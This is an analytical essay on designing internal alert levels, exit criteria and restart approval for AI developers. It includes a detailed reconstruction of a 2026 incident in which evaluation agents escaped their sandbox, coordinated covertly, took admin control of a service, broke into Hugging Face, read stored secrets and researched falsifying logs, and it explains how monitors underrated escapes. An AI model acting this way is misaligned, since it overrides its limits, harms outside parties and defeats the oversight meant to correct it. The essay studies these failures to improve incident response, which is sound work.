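Nobody has reliable frequencies for agents breaking out of test environments, so p will be a guess. A rough guess can be enough, because the developer needs to know only which side of a threshold p is on. If estimates range from 3% to 12%, everyone should agree on Level 1. If they range from 5% to 40%, people will disagree about Level 2, but they can compare the two possible mistakes. Choosing Level 2 when p is actually 5% wastes 6 units relative to Level 1, while staying at Level 1 when p is actually 40% forgoes 15 units. If the developer has no reason to favour either end of the range, it should move up to Level 2.

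Delay is a bigger problem, because the rule treats B as fixed when it shrinks while people deliberate. If the extra staff at Level 2 arrive after an agent has already done half the damage, B_2 might be 50 instead of 100, and the threshold for moving up from Level 1 rises from 15% to 90%. The company would have done better to move earlier on weaker evidence, or to spend money on a faster response, but under a literal reading of the rule it should hold back until harm is nearly certain. The rule compares raising the level now with not raising it at all. In a real incident, the tempting option is to wait an hour for better information, and the rule doesn't account for how much B would fall in that hour.

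The rule doesn't work for unforeseen events, because nobody has assigned them a probability or a loss. The nuclear guide lets the shift manager or emergency director classify such events by judgement. Even if no listed trigger has been met, they can decide whether an event's effects reasonably match the general definition of a class. To do the same, an AI developer would need to define each level in words as well as by a list of triggers, so that someone facing an unfamiliar event has something to compare it with.

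### What each level obliges staff to do

A company estimates the numbers in a cost-loss table from the duties it attaches to each alert level. If it can't say what its staff do differently at Level 2, it can't estimate what that level costs or how much loss it prevents.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) probably still has the fullest list of actions for AI developers. It was written for models already on sale, and only for those that the developer runs itself, because nobody can recall weights that the public has downloaded. Its five kinds of restriction are on the left below, each with an adaptation for a model that only the developer's staff use.

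| Restriction on a released model | Possible counterpart inside the company |
|---|---|
| Block particular users or groups | Limit the model to a named team |
| Cap how often users may query it | Cap the number of agents running at once |
| Filter outputs or remove features | Withdraw tools, network access or shared storage |
| Forbid high-stakes uses | Suspend one kind of work, such as cyber evaluations |
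| Withdraw the model or destroy it | Stop every run and lock away the weights |

O'Brien and colleagues wanted graded responses partly because a total shutdown is so disruptive that a company will put it off. If milder options are ready, the company can act while it is still unsure.

They illustrate this with an imaginary company that greatly raises the number of requests customers may send per hour. The change makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and new products multiply. Then journalists reveal that opposition forces are using the agents to destabilise a small country, while unidentified operators are using other agents to steal secrets about American computer chips. The manager of the company's round-the-clock security team takes the matter to the head of information security. The company already has a written plan for such cases, so the team restores the hourly limit.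 It exempts pre-approved customers, such as emergency services, and informs government agencies and other developers. The limit stays in place for several months while the company identifies the culprits and adds further controls.

The exemption is the part most likely to fail without preparation, because a company can't sort critical customers from ordinary ones during an emergency. A developer stopping its internal runs has a similar problem, because some of its monitoring depends on AI models, and an order to halt every model would stop that monitoring too. The developer has to list the exceptions in advance and keep the list short.

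A level should require staffing as well as restrictions. Most of the duties in the nuclear classes place people where they may be needed. The Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Action Level* describes an Alert as a condition that poses no threat to public safety but for which precautionary staffing is appropriate in case conditions at the plant worsen. The equivalent for an AI developer might be a second security engineer on duty overnight, a named person who reads every severe alert from the monitoring system, and a current telephone list of outside organisations whose systems the agents could reach. These measures cost little and raise the value of B at every higher level, because the people needed there are already on duty.

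### When nobody can rule out the danger

In two well-documented cases, developers tightened their safeguards before establishing that they needed to. These were judgements about capability, not alert levels, but both companies had to decide how much evidence should be enough.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. These are stricter protections designed for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the ASL-3 threshold to use the ordinary safeguards, though it was improving on related tasks. After releasing it, Anthropic decided to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model, even if tests had not yet shown they were needed. It wanted the protections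 working before they were required, and it expected to need practice with them.

The evidence on Opus 4 at the time suggested that it might need a higher level, but did not settle the question. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the weapons-related tests, and some outside testers told Anthropic that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. Anthropic observed that testing takes longer as a model gets close to a threshold, so a developer that insists on certainty will wait longest when it has most reason to worry. Anthropic launched the model under ASL-3 while its evaluations continued.

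OpenAI used nearly the same words about Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it had concluded the previous night, after a few days of evaluations and with advice from experts, that it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expanded its testing, paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, and slowed development of the model until the right safeguards were in place. On 1 September, 25 days after the first statement, *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that further evidence had led OpenAI to believe Astra did meet the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that finding, its staff would have spent those 25 days working under weaker controls with a model that could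 find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems.

The cost-loss rule is a better reason for the policy than one suspicion that proved correct, which can't show that the policy is right in general. "We can't rule it out" means that p is above some small number, which is enough when the burden of readiness is small relative to the loss it averts. Anthropic's main new safeguard for users was a set of models that screen requests and answers, mostly for help with biological weapons. It expected this to block some legitimate requests and add moderately to computing costs, a small burden compared with the chance of a biological attack. OpenAI gave up more by slowing work on an important model, so it needed either a higher probability or a larger averted loss to justify the step.

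The phrase is weak because someone who is worried enough can never rule anything out. Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 shows how to limit this problem. Its policy also required it to check whether the model needed the next set of safeguards, and it concluded that the model did not. The company could therefore rule out one danger but not another in the same model, so the phrase had some meaning. Other developers could give it meaning by writing down beforehand which test results would count as ruling a danger out.

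Doubt should also count for less as the steps become more disruptive. In the invented example, it is enough to justify Level 1 but falls far short of the 62.5% threshold for Level 3. The nuclear guide likewise warns against overreaction, because people can be harmed during an evacuation. But it makes one exception at the top of the scale, where doubt can be enough to justify a General Emergency. After severe damage to a reactor core, engineers may be unable to predict whether the containment building will hold, so the fact that it is still intact isn't sufficient reason to stay at a lower level. The potential loss is so large, and this last barrier so hard to assess, that plant staff have to act as though it might fail. An AI developer could reasonably adopt the same rule for an agent that has got past every control but one.

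Whatever standard it uses, a company should record whether it acted on a finding or a suspicion, because people soon lose track of the difference. On 18 August OpenAI was still describing its evidence on Astra as "preliminary", but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported the same day that the company had determined the risk to be Critical. Staff who take over a raised level weeks later could easily mistake a suspicion for a finding in the same way.

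### Who may raise a level

One argument for letting anyone raise a level is that the first person to see a problem is usually an engineer looking at one run. Each layer of management between that engineer and the decision adds delay and may weaken the warning. This happened at WHO in 2014, when field staff's warnings about Ebola failed to reach or persuade senior leaders.

Letting senior staff decide when to raise a level also has advantages. An engineer who sees one run doesn't know what is happening in the others, and may not know that another team has already explained the anomaly. A director can bring in money and people from across the company and will have to answer for the result. If raising a level is easy, it will also happen more often without good cause, and people will take the next alert less seriously. Junior employees who have the right to raise a level may also not use it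 if they would have to stop a colleague's expensive run at two in the morning.

Nuclear plants give the right to declare an emergency class to one qualified person who is always there. This is the shift manager, or the emergency director once the response centres have opened. Control-room operators often notice a change first and can recommend a different class, but they don't need to persuade anyone at headquarters. The time limit more or less forces this arrangement, since no company can reliably convene its executives within 15 minutes at night. Federal rules also require a plant to show, in a detailed analysis, that its on-shift emergency staff have no other responsibilities that would interfere with these duties. At an AI company, a rule like this would exclude the researcher running the experiment, who is busy with it and wants it to finish.

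At the other extreme, OpenAI judges capabilities through a committee. Its technical report describes a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders that assesses frontier models and their safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. This process is sensible for rating a model over several days, but too slow when an agent is already on someone else's servers. In that case, OpenAI relies on the staff it pages, whose published authority to stop work covers only the activity that set off the alarm.

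Who can raise a level should probably depend on how much harm a false alarm would do. WHO took this approach when it let a country office and a regional office agree on a Grade 1 but sent anything higher to a wider group. In the invented example, an unnecessary Level 3 does 60 times as much harm as an unnecessary Level 1. Any employee could be allowed to declare Level 1, perhaps for a day at a time unless a responder confirms it. The responder on duty could declare Level 2. Level 3 would need a named executive or that person's deputy, and a rule for when neither answers. If the responder recommends stopping every run and hears nothing within half an hour, the level should go up anyway, so that the decision doesn't depend on whether an executive is awake.

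The rule should also name the people who can't block a rise in the level. Responders should consult a research director whose deadline depends on a run, because the director has useful knowledge about it, but they should not need the director's consent to raise the level. Tech Policy Press similarly expects the full range of restrictions to work best when a company has decided in advance who owns each one and who decides to use it. In practice, that means listing names and phone numbers beside each level and updating them when people leave.

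## The warnings OpenAI received before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI apparently had no internal alert level in the full sense when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but it had received warnings. Three groups of its staff had seen agents doing things that the test environment should have prevented, and the first group saw this more than six weeks before the intrusion. Each time, the work continued or stopped for only a couple of days.

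The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The last column shows the number of days from each date to 20 July, when the company found evidence that its own agents might be responsible for the intrusion.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew | What they did | Days to 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | One internal team | OpenAI reports no action | 55 |
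| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents probing the research network | On-call responders | Advised that the run need not stop | 23 |
| 5 July | A second alert followed the failure of a shared service | Incident responders and their leaders | Opened a security incident and took the service offline | 15 |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations restarted | OpenAI doesn't name who approved it | Resumed work after closing the known flaws | 13 |
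| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody | Nothing | 9 to 7 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | Staff who dealt with suppliers' security | Asked the next day whether OpenAI's own data was affected | 4 |
| 19 July | A third alert pointed to the same evaluation | Incident responders | Began stopping it that day | 1 |
| 20 July | Evidence tied the agents to Hugging Face | Executives and teams across the company | Told Hugging Face and began a company-wide response | 0 |
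| 21 July | OpenAI published its part in the incident | Everyone | – | – |

All three alerts came on weekends, the second over the Independence Day weekend, and the intrusion began on a Saturday. This may be chance, but it is a good reason to require weekend staffing even at the lowest alert level.

### What one team saw in May

When OpenAI later reconstructed events, it found that the first signs dated from 8 May, earlier than anyone at the company had realised at the time. That day, an agent in training tried to get around its internet block because its task depended on files it couldn't reach, but the attempt failed. On 12 May another agent, also missing a file, left a written request where other agents could find it, and over the following weeks agents began to answer one another. By 26 May agents were reaching the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed both the messages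 and the forbidden access.

The 55-day count starts when that team saw the traces, because nobody could have acted on them before then. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or say whether its members told anyone else, and it is unclear whether they could have stopped other people's run.

A written trigger would have helped here because the observation, that an agent had been online when it was supposed to be offline, needed little interpretation. Under a scheme like the one in the invented example, it would have justified Level 1, with extra people on call and somebody assigned to read the agents' logs. The most useful duty would probably also have been the easiest, which was to send a message to everyone who responds to incidents, like the e-mail that WHO's rules required after a grading decision. The responders on duty a month later would then have known that agents had already found a way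 to get online.

### The decision of 27 June

On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents probing its research network. Responders correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. They also found that the agents were using a shared service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that it wasn't necessary to stop the run.

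OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. The most likely reason is that they found the explanation itself reassuring, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack. But these agents had moved beyond the test into the surrounding network, and an exemption for planned work should not cover that.

In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Chris Krebs, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, asked whether companies can spot an AI operating inside their network and shut it down quickly. OpenAI had spotted one on 27 June but didn't try to shut it down.

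It isn't clear who decided to let the run continue. OpenAI writes that the on-call staff "advised" that a stop was not required, which suggests that someone else made the decision. Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the staff "determined" that it was not required. If they could only advise, OpenAI has not named the person who took their advice, and written rules on who decides would have settled the matter. If they had the authority to stop the run, they judged that it could continue, and they needed a better rule for using that authority.

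The run was more dangerous than the responders seem to have understood. The day before, agents had gained administrator control of the shared service, and they kept using it until 4 July. OpenAI's responders didn't find the evidence until 5 July. Stopping the run on 27 June could have ended the agents' control a week earlier, with the loss of some computing time and a delay while specialists looked at what the agents were doing. Under the cost-loss rule, even a fairly small chance of serious harm justifies a step with such minor drawbacks.

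OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts its on-call staff handled that month. If most were harmless, their decision would have looked more ordinary at the time than it does now. A sensible alert level would have allowed for this by requiring responders to pause the run briefly rather than cancel it. The run would have stayed paused until someone who studies model behaviour had seen the messages, even if a security specialist thought the traffic could be explained.

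### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the shared service made it unavailable. A monitoring alert followed on 5 July. This time the responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over two days OpenAI rebuilt the service and blocked the routes it knew about, and on 6 July it reported the flaw to the software's maker. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.

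The responders found a compromised server and repaired it quickly, which was a competent response by the usual standards of computer security, but the server was only part of the problem. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware at that time of the agents' message exchange or its significance. The company's own responders had identified the exchange eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. Apparently, the people deciding what to do about the server had not received this information from either group.

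If anyone had put the three warnings together, the barrier rule borrowed from nuclear plants would have called for the top alert level. Agents had got past the network controls in May and the isolation of their test environment in June, and by 5 July they had gained administrator credentials for a service that many research jobs shared. Two barriers had therefore failed, and the third was at least in doubt. The rule only works if somebody keeps a single list of warnings, a duty that a company can assign to a named person at Level 1.

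The restart on 7 July is harder to defend than the decision of 27 June, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had seized control of one of its systems. The company appears to have restarted once it had fixed the flaws it knew about. Those fixes did not address why the agents had broken in, and agents with the same training and the same unsolvable tasks were likely to look for another way. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. Just after midnight Universal Time on 8 July, agents were on the internet again by another route, within about a day of the restart and less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

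*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist learned in six days at OpenAI. They found that OpenAI began new ExploitGym experiments on 8 July, involving tens of thousands of agents, and launched further sets on 10 and 11 July. Many of the agents that joined the message exchange came from these later launches. A rule against starting new cyber evaluations while the last incident remained unexplained could therefore have prevented the intrusion, at least in the form it took, even if OpenAI knew nothing about a threat to Hugging Face.

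### From the intrusion to the announcement

About 1,200 agents took part in the new message exchange, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 50 agents were participating within a few hours of the first message, and that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the exchange during the main phase of the attack joined in quickly.

Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, though nobody at OpenAI had stopped the agents. It fell mostly because many of their runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators that the investigators identified. The agents had also found little that helped them fool the test's automated scorer, which was their original aim.

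Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. The people who asked evidently had no reason to suspect their own agents. If OpenAI had still been at a raised alert level because of the 5 July incident, and had told staff that agents in cyber tests had taken over an internal system, somebody might have made the connection three days sooner.

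The alert that finally led to a halt came on Sunday 19 July at 12:03 Universal Time, about five in the morning in California. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In the meantime, starting at 14:43, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm. If the 30-minute rule had been in force and staff had followed it, the runs would have stopped well before the theft began.

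Even then, the responders didn't know Hugging Face was involved. On 20 July they found some of its credentials among files the agents had left behind and called the company, which had already replaced two of those credentials while investigating the same incident. OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after it happened (Fortune, 2026).

### Would the new monitoring have prevented it?

OpenAI's claim that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach is plausible, because the agents were open about what they were doing in their written reasoning, which left plenty for a monitor to catch even if some records were falsified. The agents researched ways to falsify the record of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues found that they seemed uninterested in falsifying the reasoning itself. The investigators found successful small-scale falsification in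 roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, while OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors read.

The claimed timing is a little odd, though. According to OpenAI's own timeline, agents first reached the internet some 76 hours before the first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face server. A page sent promptly after that would have come three days before the breach, and OpenAI would presumably have said so. Its figure fits better with a separate escape on the night of 9 July. If the company meant that escape, its monitoring either missed the earlier access in the replay or didn't rate it as serious enough for a page.

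The 27 June decision is a stronger reason to doubt that a page would have been enough, because people were already looking at the problem and understood much of it. Read literally, the new 30-minute rule would have forced a stop, because the alarm was correct. But a tired responder could easily record "it's only the hacking test" as a false positive. OpenAI could close this gap by defining a false positive as an alert about something that didn't happen, so an alert with an innocent explanation wouldn't count as one.

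If someone had followed the rule, there would have been time to intervene. OpenAI calculates that the agents went from running their first code on one Hugging Face machine to having wide administrative access in under 13 hours. The half hour allowed for a decision, plus another half hour for the notification, would have taken less than a tenth of that time. The pause would also have had to cover more than the run that set off the alarm, because hundreds of agents in separate runs were sharing what they learned and the others would still have had that run's discoveries.

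During the escape on 20 September, the alert quickly reached a responder. Then, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, the automatic stop failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers ended it by hand. The rule had allowed staff half an hour. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

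OpenAI's review of that incident also found a problem with detection. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitoring had not assigned the expected severity to all of the other, similar escapes. In some cases, it had treated an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for as evidence that the agent hadn't got out, even though the agent's requests had reached outside services. A monitor that makes this mistake will underrate escapes in which the agent finds nothing, which are the ones that provide an early warning.

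Still, a response as slow as September's would have been fast enough in July. If staff had been paged a day before the breach and had taken three hours to stop every run involved, they would probably have prevented it. The company's claim is therefore believable for detection but considerably weaker for prevention. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that has since made stopping runs much faster, but a person or a monitor still has to decide to stop them.

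### Why the work went on

One explanation, that OpenAI had no triggers for what its staff saw, fits May and June well. Staff recognised the behaviour both times, but no published rule required them to treat it as an emergency. OpenAI partly accepts this, since it concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response and has promised triggers for this kind of behaviour. But missing triggers can't account for 7 July. By then the company had declared a security incident, stopped the evaluations and restarted them, so it lacked a demanding condition for the restart.

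Unclear authority is also a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker. OpenAI has promised to clarify who may pause activity and approve its restoration, which suggests that this wasn't obvious in July. Employees told the *New York Times* that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. This doesn't show that either of them was involved on 27 June or 7 July, but it raises the question of how much an on-call responder felt able to decide alone on a Saturday.

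*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a *Times* report by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), mainly supports another explanation, pressure to release models on time. Months before the intrusion, two employees e-mailed top executives that they were worried nobody was adequately monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on schedule, and the employees said that no additional security measures followed. The reporters saw messages in which the employees raised their concerns. An OpenAI spokesman said that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, but that it needs to move faster.

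This is damaging for OpenAI because monitoring during tests is what failed. It doesn't establish that a deadline caused either of the summer decisions, because the e-mails were general warnings from months earlier and the model that did most of the damage had no release date to meet. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the same evaluations, was a commercial model, so a deadline may have mattered indirectly. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) concluded from the same report that OpenAI should replace its management, but he gave no further evidence about what happened in June or July.

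David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency until he resigned, argues that the company fixes safety problems only once they have emerged, a criticism that doesn't depend on any particular deadline. He makes the argument in an essay described in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. The first week of July looks very much like what he describes, since the responders repaired the flaw they had found and the company went back to work.

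If pressure or habit was the main cause, a written alert level would have helped only if it took some choices away from the people under pressure. A research director who wants a run to finish can ignore a level that recommends a pause more easily than one that automatically blocks new launches until someone outside the project signs a release.

The last explanation is that the real failures were in training and containment, and no alert level would have fixed them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and a critic of the company, told Frenkel and colleagues that OpenAI seemed to have had very bad security and sloppy training practices. OpenAI's own findings give this some support. In training, models had sometimes earned rewards after getting around the limits of their environment, and they probed those limits more often as one of the runs that produced the main model went on. The evaluation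 then gave them a strong reason to do it again. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that using the instructions and software of its commercial coding product could cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of its former rate. If this result holds up, a standing safeguard could have prevented more harm than most emergency measures.

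Training can explain why the agents tried to get out, but not why staff who had seen them do it let the evaluations continue. The delay between the first warning and the response may also have made the danger worse, because the main model was still in training during the weeks when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet. If someone had paused training in late May to close those routes, the model would have had less opportunity to learn the habits it showed in July.

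Alert levels only work if staff notice the incidents that should raise them. On 18 June, between the first two warnings, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later, while reviewing its models' past activity, so staff could not have applied any alert trigger to it in June.

The best explanation on the public evidence is that OpenAI failed to stop the work because it had no way to combine what its teams knew and no strict condition for the restart. Pressure may have contributed to both. Outsiders have not been able to test this explanation properly. Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, but did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes. METR has since called for independent inquiries into root causes. The Decoder reports that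 these would have to establish whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. To explain the staff decisions in this case, an investigator would also need the on-call notes from 27 June and the name of whoever approved the restart.

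## How a level is lowered

A company can lower an alert level too soon or keep it raised long after the reason for it has gone. Which mistake is more likely depends mostly on how much the raised level burdens the people who decide when to lower it.

When an alert level has stopped work, developers will be tempted to lower it early. A paused training run wastes money and researchers' time every day, and everyone on the project can see this. The danger is harder to see, especially once engineers have fixed the flaw that led them to raise the level. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, two days after it took a compromised service offline, which fits this pattern.

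The people who set an alert level tend to leave it raised if it puts little burden on them. Suppose a head of security could safely send the extra night staff home. Nobody will notice if she does and nothing happens, but if an agent breaks out the following week, she will have to explain herself, even if the extra staff couldn't have stopped it. Keeping the level where it is carries no such risk for her, so she keeps it, and her successor probably will too.

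### A level that stayed up

In March 2002, the US government introduced a five-colour terrorism scale, running from green to red. The scale was public, unlike an internal alert level, but it also set duties for federal agencies. The presidential directive that created the scale required officials to review the level at regular intervals, but they had no written condition for lowering it and no date on which it would lapse.

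The national level started at yellow and never went below it in nine years. Officials raised the whole country to orange five times between September 2002 and December 2003, and each time they lowered it back to yellow within about a month. Orange was expensive because cities had to pay their police overtime. Yellow required little beyond what agencies were already doing, so nobody had much reason to argue for blue, the next level down, and an official who approved blue shortly before an attack would have risked losing their job.

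After British police broke up a plot to blow up transatlantic airliners in August 2006, the Department of Homeland Security put flights from Britain at red and all other commercial flights in or bound for the United States at orange. It lowered the red level after three days but kept commercial aviation at orange until it abolished the scale in April 2011, more than four and a half years later.

If the duties at a raised level are worth the effort year after year, a company should make them standing safeguards and reset the scale. Otherwise its staff will come to treat the raised level as normal, and they will have fewer levels left to move up to when something new happens.

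### Exit criteria

The most direct remedy is to write the exit criteria before anyone raises the level. If the level responds to agents breaking out of a test, the developer might require its engineers to explain how the agents got out and why they tried. It might also ask a team that didn't build the repairs to attack them, and replay the incident to see whether the monitoring now raises an alarm.

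A period without alarms is often a bad reason to lower the level, because raising the level may have stopped the runs that were causing alarms. In that case, the developer needs evidence from work that resembles the paused work, such as a smaller run under closer watch.

The clearest recent use of exit criteria at an AI company was in a security drive that no single incident prompted. Anthropic began the drive in early April because its exposure was growing faster than its defences, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet "strict exit criteria" before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic hasn't published the criteria, so outsiders can't tell how strict they were.

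In the same month, Anthropic froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and rewards it uses to train its models, for roughly a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Every repaired environment had to pass certification again before it could enter another training run. Because each environment was certified separately, a problem that was slow to fix in one didn't delay the others.

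Exit criteria take time to write, and people write them without knowing what the next incident will look like. A criterion may therefore turn out to be irrelevant, or impossible to meet for a reason unrelated to safety. Teams under pressure may also meet a criterion's wording without achieving its purpose. Most of these problems are manageable if a named person can waive a criterion and has to record why. Anyone who reviews the records later can also see whether waivers have become routine.

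### Separate thresholds for entry and exit

Some levels depend on a number, such as an estimated chance of harm. If the same threshold is used for raising and lowering the level, the level will keep changing while the number hovers near that threshold. An alert scheme can avoid this by setting the threshold for leaving a level below the threshold for entering it. Thermostats use the same method, called hysteresis, when they switch heating on and off at slightly different temperatures.

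In the invented example used earlier, the developer moves from Level 1 to Level 2 when its estimate of the chance of harm exceeds 15%. Suppose the estimate changes over ten days as shown below. Under the two-threshold rule, the developer returns to Level 1 only when the estimate falls below 10%.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of harm | 14% | 16% | 14% | 17% | 13% | 16% | 14% | 12% | 9% | 8% |
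| Level with one threshold | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Level with two thresholds | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The level changes six times with one threshold and twice with two. But using two thresholds keeps the level at 2 for four extra days (days 3, 5, 7 and 8), when Level 1 would have been the better choice based on that day's estimate alone.

If the example's costs and losses are daily figures, Level 2 costs 9 units more than Level 1 and prevents 60 more units of loss if harm occurs. Each extra day at Level 2 therefore has an expected net cost of 9 − 60p units, where p is the chance of harm. For the four extra days, this is 0.6, 1.2, 0.6 and 1.8 units, or 4.2 in total. Those days avoid four changes of level, so the second threshold is worth having if each change costs more than about 1.05 units. Each change probably does cost more than that, because Level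 2 restricts the model to a small team, and every change means removing or restoring everyone else's access.

A wider gap between the thresholds would mean fewer changes but more days at an unnecessarily high level. Staff would also learn less about the current danger from the level, because at an estimate of 12% the developer could be at either one, depending on what happened last week.

### Expiry dates

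In April 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced its colour-coded threat levels with the National Terrorism Advisory System. The new system has two kinds of alert, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for one that is also specific and expected soon. Every alert expires on a set date unless the department extends it. Between alerts there is no level, so no official has to sign an order that seems to declare the country safe.

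This ended the permanent yellow level but may have made alerts too rare, since the department issued none of either kind in the system's first ten years. In December 2015 it added a milder notice, the bulletin, for general trends in terrorism. Bulletins also have end dates, usually a few months away, but the department kept replacing each one with another for about four years, until it left a long gap in 2020. Because of the end dates, officials had to write down their reasons again every few months, which the colour scale had never required, but those who wanted to renew a bulletin had little trouble doing it.

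It is difficult for an AI developer to decide what should happen on the date a raised level expires. Extra night staffing can end automatically. But a paused run shouldn't restart merely because nobody held a meeting, so the date should force a decision about the pause. Whoever wants the pause to continue gives reasons. If nobody comes forward, the question goes to someone more senior, and the run stays off in the meantime.

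In November 2026, Anthropic adopted a restriction that ends after a fixed period. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to create later ones. The restriction then ends, regardless of what Anthropic has learned about the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has recommended 60 to 90 days and says that the company may lengthen its own period. A fixed period is easy to follow, but the rule's scope is open to interpretation. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, points out that safety work is exempt and that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work.

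### A restart that someone else approves

Even honest people who want a run to continue are badly placed to judge whether it can, because they know the arguments for continuing much better than the arguments against.

Companies don't always separate the person who clears an alarm from the person whose work it interrupts. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a model's session and alert the employee using the model, who then reviews the session and may let it continue if the alarm was false. This is sensible for minor alarms, since the user knows the task and getting a second person's approval after every interruption would be too burdensome. It is less suitable for serious alarms, because the person deciding whether to continue is also waiting for the result.

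Separate approval has drawbacks too, because an outsider to the project is slower and knows less about it. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about training environments as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in use too long. Anthropic doesn't say whom the reviewers worked for, but independence alone wouldn't have corrected their mistakes. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

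An independent approver may also be too cautious. Someone who gets all the blame for a bad restart and no credit for a successful one will find reasons to wait, which again risks leaving the level at yellow permanently. The approver therefore needs exit criteria and a deadline. Once the team shows that it has met the criteria, the approver should have, say, two working days to agree or explain in writing what is missing.

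### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, proposed a stricter expiry date for governments' emergency powers in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). After a terrorist attack, a president could use them alone for a week or two. The legislature could then extend them for about two months by a simple majority. The next two months would need 60% of the vote, the two after that 70%, and every later renewal 80%. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a simple majority for the first extension of a state of emergency and 60% for any later one.

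Ackerman worried that emergency powers become normal. Just after an attack, almost everyone votes for them. Six months later, the government has grown used to them, and its own party can keep renewing them without much thought. Under the rule he proposed, the longer an emergency lasts, the fewer doubters it takes to end it. He also wanted to give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, so that the doubters would know what the government was doing.

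The main objection is that the required majority rises over time, whether or not the danger has fallen. If the threat is just as real in the seventh month, slightly more than a fifth of the legislators can end the powers that deal with it, or demand something unrelated in return for their votes. A defender of the proposal can answer that a danger lasting that long calls for ordinary laws, passed after ordinary debate. That answer works well for surveillance or detention, but less well for a company, which may have no ordinary rule ready to replace the emergency one.

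The proposal carries over poorly to AI developers, in part because a government may enjoy its emergency powers, while a company with a paused training run is losing money and wants to resume. Making each renewal of the pause harder would help those who want to resume, who are already likely to win. A developer could reverse the rule and require more votes for an early restart than for a late one, but the same objection would apply, because waiting doesn't make a run safer. Ackerman's original version fits better where a raised level gives executives something they might like to keep, such as the right to withhold information from most of the staff.

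Boards are also small, so rounding to whole votes removes most of the gradual rise. On a board of eight, a simple majority and a 60% majority both require five votes, 70% requires six and 80% requires seven.

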